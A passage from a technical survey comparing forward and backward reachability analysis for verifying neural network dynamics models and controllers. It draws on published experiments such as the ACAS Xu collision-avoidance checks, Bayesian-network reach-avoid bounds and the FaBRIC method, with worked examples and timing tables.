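Unlike the backward closure, this search never expands an earlier set to fill whole cells. Its sets therefore stay exact for the rounded system, and every warning corresponds to a real path of that system. However, the search is not guaranteed to end, because paths could in principle continue backward forever without reaching a valid starting state, though Bak and Tran never saw this happen.

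The search found collisions in less than a minute, and replaying them without rounding also produced collisions. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system commanded a turn back into it. Bak and Tran then limited the aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and halved the grid spacing for positions and speeds. With these changes, they proved the rounded system safe by checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. They assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies straight, and they checked for collisions only once per second.

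The proof covers the rounded system, and an engineer can make it cover the real controller by building the rounding into the controller. The same is not possible for a neural dynamics model, because the physical system does not round its own state. Rounding would still let one run of the network give the next state for a whole cell, but the analyst would have to treat the rounding as model error. The network's Lipschitz constant bounds this error, and adding the bound to the computed next state gives a set that contains the cell's image, as in the forward construction.

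### Actions that aim at a cell

Abstractions also serve to design controllers, and there the backward test changes from "meets" to "lies inside". Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*, consider systems of the form

x' = Ax + Bu + q + w

with known matrices A and B, a known offset q and random noise w whose distribution is unknown. They want a controller that reaches a goal and avoids a critical region with high probability. Forward abstractions usually pick a few values of u and bound where each one leads. Badings and colleagues instead define an action by its destination, a target point d at the center of some cell. Its backward reachable set contains the states from which some allowed input leads to d when the noise is zero. The action is available in a cell only if this set contains the whole cell.

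For example, if x' = x + u + w with u between −1 and 1, and the target point is 1.25, the backward reachable set is [0.25, 2.25]. With cells of width 0.5, the action is available in [0.5, 1], [1, 1.5] and [1.5, 2], but not in [0, 0.5], because the state 0.1 would need an input of 1.15.

The graph must not offer an action that some state in the cell cannot carry out, so inner approximations of the preimages are the safe choice, whereas an avoid proof needs outer ones. If an inner approximation is too small, the controller only loses options. Reed and colleagues build their graph in the compressed space that a neural encoder produces, so they need both inclusions. The encoder's preimage of the compressed unsafe region must contain the original unsafe region, and its preimage of the compressed goal must lie inside the original goal. They guarantee both with a chosen statistical confidence.

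Each action aims at a point d. From any state in the cell, the controller picks the input that cancels the difference, so the next state is d + w. The probabilities of landing in each cell therefore depend on the action but not on the starting cell. With 1,000 cells and one action for each, the graph has about a million distinct transition probabilities instead of up to a billion. Badings and colleagues estimate an interval for each probability from samples of the noise, then choose the controller that does best in the worst case within those intervals. *Correct-by-Construction Control for Stochastic and Uncertain Dynamical Models via Formal Abstractions* (2023) explains that a forward method gets a set of distributions for each action, which is harder to reason about, but the backward method needs more control over the system.

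A simple drone model with a position, a velocity and one input illustrates the need for control. The states that can reach a given point in one step form a line segment, which cannot contain a cell, so no action is ever available. Badings and colleagues solve this by treating two time steps as one, which gives the controller two inputs to choose. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2022) replaces target points with target sets to handle models with uncertain parameters.

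This method learns only the distribution of the noise. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Nazeri, Badings et al., 2025) extends it to nonlinear dynamics that can only be sampled, given a bound on how fast the function changes. Each sample consists of a state, an input and the resulting noise-free next state. Suppose the next state lies 0.3 inside the edge of the target set, and the distance between two starting states can at most double in one step. Then every start within 0.15 of the sampled one also lands in the target under the same input. The union of these neighborhoods is an inner approximation of the backward reachable set, obtained without computing a preimage directly.

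To decide whether an action is available, Nazeri and colleagues tile the cell with small boxes and enlarge the target set until every box lies inside some sample's neighborhood. A larger target is easier to hit but gives less information about where the system will be next, so they cap its size. The method produced useful lower bounds on the probability of success for a pendulum, a damped oscillator and a car-parking task, with 95% confidence in each abstraction as a whole. It needs so many samples that it only works for systems with few state variables. These tests used ordinary equations for the dynamics, but a neural dynamics model would easily supply the samples and Lipschitz constant the method needs, since running it forward takes little time and its weights give a Lipschitz constant.

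### Backward in time, forward through the network

In *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues model the dynamics with a learned Bayesian neural network. This kind of network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values, so its predictions include a measure of the model's uncertainty. Wicker and colleagues compute a lower bound on the probability that a controlled system reaches a goal within N steps without leaving a safe region.

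They divide the state space into a grid and work backward from the last time step. At step N the bound K is 1 for cells in the goal and 0 elsewhere. For each earlier step k and each safe cell c outside the goal, the algorithm then does the following:

1. Choose a threshold v, equal to the largest value of K at step k + 1 among the cells near c.
2. Sample a set of weights and widen it to a small box of weights.
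3. Pass the cell, its control input and the weight box forward through the network with interval bounds, and add a margin for noise. The result is a box that contains the next state.
4. Accept the weight box if every cell that meets this next-state box has K at least v.
5. After enough samples, set the bound for c to v × ηⁿ × (probability of the accepted weights), where η is the probability that the noise in one state variable stays within its margin.

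With v = 0.9, η = 0.99, four state variables and accepted weights of total probability 0.8, the bound is 0.9 × 0.96 × 0.8, or about 0.69.

Wicker and colleagues use a recursion that propagates probabilities backward in time, but each pass through the network computes a forward bound on the image of a cell, not a preimage. In the terms of this section, they build the forward graph and then search it from the goal.

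Wicker and colleagues tested their method on a point mass that steers around obstacles on a plane, with two positions, two velocities and two control forces. The Bayesian network has one hidden layer of 50 units. With controllers trained in the usual way, 79% to 82% of simulated runs succeeded on the three obstacle layouts, but the average certified bound was only about 0.2. They then used the same recursion to choose the input that gave the best bound for each cell. The average bound rose to between 0.60 and 0.79, and at least 94% of simulated runs succeeded. Certifying 50 steps took six hours on 90 logical processor cores.

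Deeper networks gave looser bounds in a separate test with 12 units per layer, where the average bound fell from 0.81 for one layer to 0.76 for two and 0.62 for three. Drawing more weight samples raised the three-layer figure to 0.87 but took 1.5 times as long, so much of the drop came from too few samples. The bounds hold for the real point mass only as far as the distribution over weights describes it correctly, which depends on the training method. On one layout, the trained controller had an average bound of 0.40 with variational inference, a faster approximation that tends to understate uncertainty, and 0.21 with a slower sampling method.

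## When backward construction is tighter or cheaper than forward construction

Building a finite abstraction from exact images gives the same graph as building it from exact preimages. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on how much computation each takes and how many spurious transitions its approximations introduce.

### Counting the queries

Suppose the grid has N cells and the backward closure of the unsafe cells contains M of them. The forward construction bounds one image per cell, which makes N queries. The backward construction bounds one preimage per cell of the closure, which makes M (plus 2n more if trajectories can leave the domain). If an image query takes time c_f and a preimage query takes time c_b, backward construction is cheaper when

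M · c_b < N · c_f

On the eight-cell grid for the fold model, M was 3 and N was 8, so backward construction is faster there if a preimage query takes less than 8/3 times as long as an image query.

M, the number of cells in the backward closure, can be anything from the number of unsafe cells to the total N, depending on the model. With 20 intervals per state variable, a four-dimensional grid has 160,000 cells, and an unsafe box two intervals wide in each variable fills 16 of them. On a piece where x' = Cx + d and C is invertible, the volume of a set's preimage is the set's volume divided by |det C|. If the model halves all distances, |det C| is 1/16, and the volume grows from 16 cells to 256, then 4,096, then 65,536 over three steps back, unless the preimages extend outside the domain first. If the model doubles all distances, the volume shrinks 16-fold per step, and each step back adds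 only a few cells to the closure.

M is unknown until the search ends, so an analyst who can't guess it can alternate between the two constructions, giving each equal computing time, and stop when either one finishes. This takes at most about twice as long as running the faster construction alone.

### The price of one query

A preimage query usually takes longer than an image query. Akinwande and colleagues explain that a backward program contains the forward problem, because it encodes the system's dynamics and also requires the next state to lie in the target. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) states that no scalable algorithm solves the backward problem directly, and instead computes a box around the preimage.

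*Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025), the forward method that Akinwande and colleagues build on, also records which functions depend on which variables and leaves the irrelevant ones out of each integer program. A backward program can leave out less, because requiring the next state to lie in U involves every state variable that U limits. The forward method loses most of this advantage with a neural dynamics model, because one network predicts all the variables through the same hidden layers.

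For every kind of model, the size of the region affects how tight the bounds are. An image query bounds the network over one cell, while a preimage query starts with the whole domain. Over the cell [0.5, 1], both units of the fold model are stable, and one pass gives the exact image. Over [−2, 2], both are unstable, and the linear bounds exclude nothing. Cutting the domain into smaller pieces, or refining it as DRiPy does, restores the tightness but adds passes for every target. In the worst case, the pieces must be as small as the grid cells, and a single preimage query takes as many passes as the whole forward construction.

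Backward construction takes less computation per target when many targets can share the same bounds. If the targets are boxes from one grid, their constraints Hx' ≤ h all have the same matrix H, because the faces are axis-aligned, and only h changes. One pair of linear bounds on each next-state variable, computed once per region, therefore works for every target. The targets can no longer share these bounds if the analyst refines the domain or tunes the slopes separately for each one.

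Exact methods share even more computation across targets, because one march of Vincent and Schwager's method can be reused for many of them. Computing a preimage also avoids the projection that an image requires when C is singular, so for a network small enough to enumerate, a preimage query can take less computation than an image query.

A third way to share work is to store the graph of the model once, as a hybrid zonotope. Zhang and Xu show for recurrent networks that this stored graph gives both forward and backward sets, with matching sizes. The forward query now takes as much computation as the backward one, partly because it carries the binary variables for the whole domain instead of just one cell.

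Image queries are also easier to run in parallel. All N cells are known at the start, which suits GPU methods such as Shen and Chou's. The backward search finds its targets round by round, so it can process only one round's cells in parallel.

### Searching forward from a small initial set

An avoid proof doesn't need the full forward graph either. An analyst can start with the cells that contain initial states, bound their images, add the cells those images meet, and repeat until no new cells appear. If the search visits R cells, it makes R image queries, and the system is safe if none of those cells touches U. In the fold model, a start in [0, 0.5] leads to [−1, −0.5], then to [−0.5, 0], then back to [−1, −0.5]. The proof takes three image queries, the same number as the backward closure, but each takes less computation than a backward query.

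So the comparison is often between R·c_f and M·c_b. R tends to be small when the initial set is small and the model settles, for example toward an equilibrium. It approaches N when the initial set fills much of the domain or when the images spread out.

The choice between backward and forward construction also depends on what will change later. A backward closure stays valid when the initial states change, and checking a new initial set only requires looking up whether its cells lie in the closure. A forward search stays valid when the unsafe set changes, so adding a second obstacle requires only one more lookup, while a backward search has to compute the new obstacle's closure and take the union with the old one. The full forward graph stays valid under both changes and can also be used to answer questions about reaching goals. Retraining the network invalidates all of these results.

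Bak and Tran come closest to measuring N against M. They compare their backward search for the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks with an earlier forward abstraction of Horizontal CAS, a simpler related system. The forward study analysed 74 million cells in 227 CPU-hours, most of it spent on the networks. Bak and Tran fixed the two aircraft speeds at that study's values, 200 and 185 feet per second. Rounding positions to 250 feet gave them 38,400 unsafe sets to start from: 16 positions, 240 headings, 5 previous advisories and 2 cases for vertical motion. They proved all of them safe in 60.6 seconds.

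That run used a server with 128 virtual CPUs, so it took up to about 2.2 CPU-hours. The saving is therefore roughly 100-fold in processor time, much less than the two running times suggest at first sight. The comparison is uneven in other ways too:

- Horizontal CAS has fewer and smaller networks and a shorter operating range, which should have made the forward analysis easier.
- The forward method can allow for sensor error, inexact turns and pilot delay. The backward search assumes there are none.
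- Because it rounds the state, the backward search never has to bound the network.
- The figure of 38,400 counts only the starting sets. The search also visited earlier sets, whose number Bak and Tran don't report.

In both studies the network is the controller, and Bak and Tran's backward step takes unusually little computation because it uses the exact inverse of the known physics. That step is not available when the dynamics model is itself a neural network.

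### How errors grow with each step

Every approximate method makes its sets slightly too large. How this excess changes depends on whether the model brings states together or drives them apart. On an affine piece x' = Cx + d, the largest and smallest singular values of C, σ_max(C) and σ_min(C), are the greatest and least factors by which C stretches any vector.

Suppose the next state is y = Cx + d, where x is the current state. In forward analysis, an error e in x becomes Ce in y, so its length grows by at most a factor of σ_max(C). Backward analysis solves the same equation for x, so an error e in y becomes C⁻¹e in x, and its length can grow by a factor of up to 1/σ_min(C).

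Take x' = 0.5x, and suppose the computation rounds each end of its interval outward by 0.01 at every step. Backward, the error doubles before each new 0.01 is added. After ten steps it is

0.01 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) = 10.23

Forward, the error halves each time, so it is 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/512), or just under 0.02. The model x' = 2x swaps the two results:

| Model | Forward error after 10 steps | Backward error after 10 steps |
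|---|---|---|
| x' = 0.5x | under 0.02 | 10.23 |
| x' = x | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| x' = 2x | 10.23 | under 0.02 |

These figures are absolute errors. Backward analysis looks much better when tightness is measured by the ratio of computed to true volume, as in the INVPROP and PREMAP experiments. For x' = 0.5x, an unsafe interval of width 1 has a ten-step preimage of width 1,024, so an excess of 10.23 at each end is only 1% of the true width. In the forward direction, an initial interval of width 1 shrinks to about 0.001 in ten steps, so an excess of 0.02 at each end is about 20 times the true width.

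On a fixed grid, the absolute excess matters because the cells don't scale with the sets. With cells of width 0.5, the forward interval, including its excess, fits into at most two cells. The backward excess of 20.46 covers about 41 extra cells, each of which requires its own preimage query and may contain initial states.

The relative error still helps show which proofs succeed. A state that is wrongly included ten steps back, 10.23 from the true preimage, ends up 10.23/1,024, or about 0.01, from U. In this example, backward analysis raises false alarms only about states that come within 0.01 of U, while the forward margin is 0.02. The large backward error therefore mainly adds cells to process. On a grid with exact edges, the two verdicts must agree because both directions search the same graph.

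Contraction hurts backward construction more when a network has to be bounded, because the backward sets expand, which makes more units unstable and loosens the linear bounds for the next step. Forward bounds improve under contraction because the forward sets shrink.

A bounded domain limits how much the rounding error can grow. With D = [−2, 2] and U = [0.5, 1], the successive preimages of U in D under x' = 0.5x are [1, 2], {2}, and the empty set. The rounded computation gives [0.99, 2], [1.97, 2], and the empty set. The error grows little here because the sets leave the domain after two steps. It can grow for longest when U lies close to a stable equilibrium, because the preimages then take many steps to reach the edge of D.

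ReLU models can also contract some directions to zero. When enough units are off, C is singular, σ_min(C) is zero, and the backward factor is infinite. For x' = ReLU(x) with the target [0.005, 0.5], no negative state reaches the target, because all of them move to 0. Widening the target by 0.01 includes 0, which adds all of [−2, 0] to the preimage. The same piece causes no trouble in forward analysis, since any error in a negative state disappears.

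Many systems contract in some directions and expand in others. With x' = 2x and y' = 0.5y, forward errors double along x and backward errors double along y. The double integrator used in many of the controller experiments is similarly balanced without its controller. Its state matrix has singular values of about 1.62 and 0.62, so errors can grow by a factor of up to about 1.62 per step both forward and backward. A controller that steers the system to rest adds contraction, which tends to favour forward analysis.

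### Mitchell's comparison

Mitchell (2007), in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, reaches a similar conclusion for systems in continuous time. A small error in the initial state grows quickly if the Jacobian of the dynamics has eigenvalues with large positive real parts. Running time backward flips the signs of the eigenvalues, so errors that shrink quickly in forward time grow quickly in backward time.

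Mitchell's example is a toggle circuit, whose output should have twice the period of its input. Earlier work had verified it by forward analysis. He computed the eigenvalues along a simulated run and found real parts of about −1,000 or lower, even after rescaling time to suit the circuit's speed. Forward errors vanish almost immediately in such a system, while backward errors could grow by a factor of e^1000 or more over the short run he simulated.

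Changing the algorithm doesn't help, because the difficulty comes from the set being computed. Running a forward tool on the reversed dynamics would also produce a backward set, but the errors would grow just as fast.

That trick often can't be used with a ReLU model, because it requires every state to have a unique past. Mitchell assumes unique pasts, and his error analysis also assumes smooth dynamics. He warns that this analysis may not carry over to algorithms that work on a discretised system, which have a different kind of approximation error. The per-step factors σ_max and 1/σ_min are the discrete counterpart of his argument and don't depend on smoothness. But a grid changes where the errors enter, as the shared graph shows.

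Mitchell's other result concerns inputs, and he notes that it also holds for discrete systems. Forward and backward analysis are equally valid for checking whether the system is safe under every possible input. Forward analysis can fail when checking whether some input keeps the system safe, but the backward set of states that reach U under every input gives the right answer.

He shows this with a point that moves right at speed 1 while a controller picks its vertical velocity, between −1 and 1. The point can start anywhere with x from 0 to 2 and y from −2 to 2, and the unsafe box covers x from 5 to 7 and y from −4 to 4. A point that starts at (2, 0) cannot avoid the box, because it reaches x = 5 after 3 seconds, having moved at most 3 units up or down.

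The matching forward set contains the positions that, whatever the controller does, at least one initial state reaches. After t seconds it has shrunk to y between −(2 − t) and 2 − t, and it disappears after 2 seconds, at x = 4. It never touches the unsafe box, so relying on it would lead to the wrong conclusion that the system is safe.

It can also err the other way. If the initial set covers y from −4 to 4 and the unsafe box covers only −2 to 2, the forward set lasts long enough to touch the box. Every start is still safe, because the controller can steer up from the upper half and down from the lower half.

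The forward set is defined by fixing the input before the initial state, whereas a controller chooses its input after seeing the state. This limits the direction of the search, but an analyst may still find the edges by either forward or backward construction. One can compute images for each cell and input, label the edges with the inputs, and then search the graph backward from U for cells where every input leads to U.

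### Trajectories that split around an obstacle

Rober and colleagues describe a case in which forward analysis fails on a safe system. A ground robot moves in the plane by x' = x + u, where the velocity u is the output of a network with two layers of ten units. They trained the network on 100,000 examples to steer around an obstacle filling the square from −1 to 1 in both coordinates.

When the robot starts near (−5, 1), all its trajectories pass above the obstacle, and a forward tool certifies safety. When it starts in a square with sides of length 1 centred on (−5, 0), some trajectories pass above the obstacle and some below. The forward tool keeps a single convex set at each step, which has to contain both groups and everything in between, including the obstacle, so after 0.5 seconds it fails to certify safety. The backward algorithm HyBReach-LP, with 12 guided partitions, takes 2.0 seconds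 and proves safety, because the sets of states that lead into the obstacle stay close to it.

Rober and colleagues also trained a faulty controller that steers toward the obstacle from some states. The backward sets for this controller expanded to include the initial set, so the method did not certify it as safe.

The forward analysis might have succeeded if the initial square had been split into many small squares. Rober and colleagues argue that splitting would be hard in practice because each part would have to go in one direction only, which requires a perfect cut along the boundary that the network has learned. That is true of a cut into two parts, but many small parts don't need a perfect cut. A ReLU controller is continuous, so over a fixed number of steps the states reached from a small enough square stay close together, even if the square straddles the boundary. If the true trajectories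 keep some distance from the obstacle, an analysis with small enough squares will prove that they avoid it, at least when the bounds tighten as the squares shrink.

Trajectories near the boundary can't jump from one side of the obstacle to the other, and the velocity field that the network imitates suggests where they go instead. On the horizontal axis to the left of the obstacle, its horizontal speed is 1 + 2/x, which is 0.6 at x = −5 and zero at x = −2. A robot exactly on the axis therefore slows down and never gets past x = −2, one unit short of the obstacle. States close to the axis linger there before they turn off. Small squares near the boundary would have to follow this slow, spreading motion, so most of the computation would be in a narrow strip. Rober and colleagues did not run such an experiment.

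A forward abstraction on a grid would also have avoided the original failure. It stores the reached states as separate cells, so cells above and below the obstacle never merge into one convex set. Spurious transitions near x = −2 could still lead into the obstacle if the cells were coarse. So the 2.0-second success is good evidence against forward analysis with single convex sets, but weaker evidence against constructing a graph forward.

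The fold model has the reverse problem. Forward analysis handles it easily, but a backward tool that keeps one convex set can't separate the two ends of its preimage. Single-set tools have trouble with splitting trajectories when run forward and with merging trajectories when run backward.

### Running forward from the start and backward from the target

An analyst can also use both directions on the same problem. In their FaBRIC strategy (March 2026), Akinwande and colleagues divide a horizon of T steps into F forward steps and B backward steps. For an avoid proof, they check that

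1. the forward sets for steps 0 to F don't touch the unsafe set, and
2. the forward set at step F doesn't touch any of the outer sets for 0 to B steps before the unsafe set.

A trajectory that became unsafe by step F would violate the first condition, and one that became unsafe later would violate the second because it would lie in one of the backward sets at step F. A reach proof requires the forward set at step F to lie inside an inner set of states that are certain to reach the goal.

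Because a backward step takes more computation, they made at least three quarters of the steps forward: 15 of 20 for the TORA cart, 47 of 50 for the unicycle and 8 of 10 for attitude control. They compared the combined method with forward analysis alone, using the algorithm from *Polyhedral Enclosures*. The times are in seconds:

| Benchmark and controller | Forward alone (both proofs) | Combined, avoid proof | Combined, reach proof |
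|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, small | 2.0 | 6.4 | 10.9 |
| TORA, medium | 2.2 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| TORA, large | 3.3 | 8.9 | 16.7 |
| Unicycle, small | 1,303 | 292 | 281 |
| Unicycle, medium | 1,158 | 260 | 261 |
| Unicycle, large | 2,928 | 409 | 385 |
| Attitude, small | 6,980 | 4,001 | 8,365 |
| Attitude, medium | 5,823 | 3,459 | 7,350 |
| Attitude, large | 7,223 | 4,182 | 10,659 |

On TORA, the combined method was about three times slower for the avoid proof and five times slower for the reach proof. Forward analysis finishes in a few seconds there, so the backward steps only add time. On the unicycle, the combined method was between 4 and 7.6 times faster for either proof. On attitude control, it was about 1.7 times faster for the avoid proof but slower for the reach proof. The reach proof needs an inner set and many forward runs to certify that set.

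One forward run settles both properties, while the combined method needs separate backward runs for each. With its times for the two properties added together, the combined method is 2.2 to 3.7 times as fast as the forward method on the unicycle, but takes 1.8 to 2.1 times as long on attitude control. This sum is somewhat unfair to the combined method, because both proofs use the same forward steps and could probably share them.

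In the unicycle example, running only 3 of the 50 steps backward saved more than 1,000 of the 1,303 seconds for the small controller. The last forward steps were presumably the hardest, with the widest sets and the loosest bounds, but the reported totals don't show how the time was divided among steps. Akinwande and colleagues chose F and B by hand and leave an automatic choice for future work, so a better split might improve these figures.

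### Evidence for learned dynamics models

No published experiment seems to have built the same abstraction of a learned dynamics model in both directions and compared the results. Vincent and Schwager come closest. They ran the march in both directions over 50 steps on a learned pendulum model, but give a running time only for the forward run. They also used the runs for different purposes, the forward run to prove that every state in the starting box is back in the box after 50 steps, and the backward run to look for the states that end near rest. Zhang and Xu's theorem covers a learned plant in both directions, but it gives the sizes of the sets, which are little guide to solving times. Shen and Chou tested their method on forward analysis, and Yang and colleagues built their abstraction only forward.

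The rules about query counts, reuse and error growth hold for any model because they follow from definitions and arithmetic. The case for backward analysis when trajectories split, the gains from combining directions, and the 100-fold saving in aircraft collision avoidance all come from neural feedback loops.

Two differences make it hard to transfer these results from controllers to neural dynamics models. First, a neural dynamics model lacks the known physics that helps backward methods for controllers, so backward queries should take relatively more computation. Second, a ReLU dynamics model has no curved physics to enclose, and enclosing such physics causes much of the looseness in the controller experiments. Only a direct test would show which effect is larger.

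| Condition | Direction it favours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The unsafe set's closure fills a small share of the grid | Backward | Query count; one uneven comparison on controllers |
| The initial set is small and the model settles down | Forward, from the initial cells only | Query count |
| The initial states will change but the unsafe set will not | Backward | The closure stays valid |
| The unsafe set will change but the initial states will not | Forward | The reached cells stay valid |
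| Many different properties of one model need checking | Forward, full graph | One graph serves them all |
| The model brings states together, or many ReLU units are off | Forward | Error growth; Mitchell's analysis in continuous time |
| The model drives states apart | Backward | Error growth |
| The model contracts in some directions and expands in others | Neither alone | Error growth |
| Trajectories split around the unsafe set and the tool keeps one convex set | Backward | One controller experiment |
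| Distant states move to the same place and the tool keeps one convex set | Forward | The fold model |
| The question is whether some input keeps the system safe | Backward search, with edges found either way | Mitchell's proof |
| Forward analysis already finishes in seconds | Forward | Controller experiments on TORA |
| The horizon is long and forward analysis is slow | Forward from the start, then a few steps backward from the target | Controller experiments on the unicycle; mixed on attitude control |
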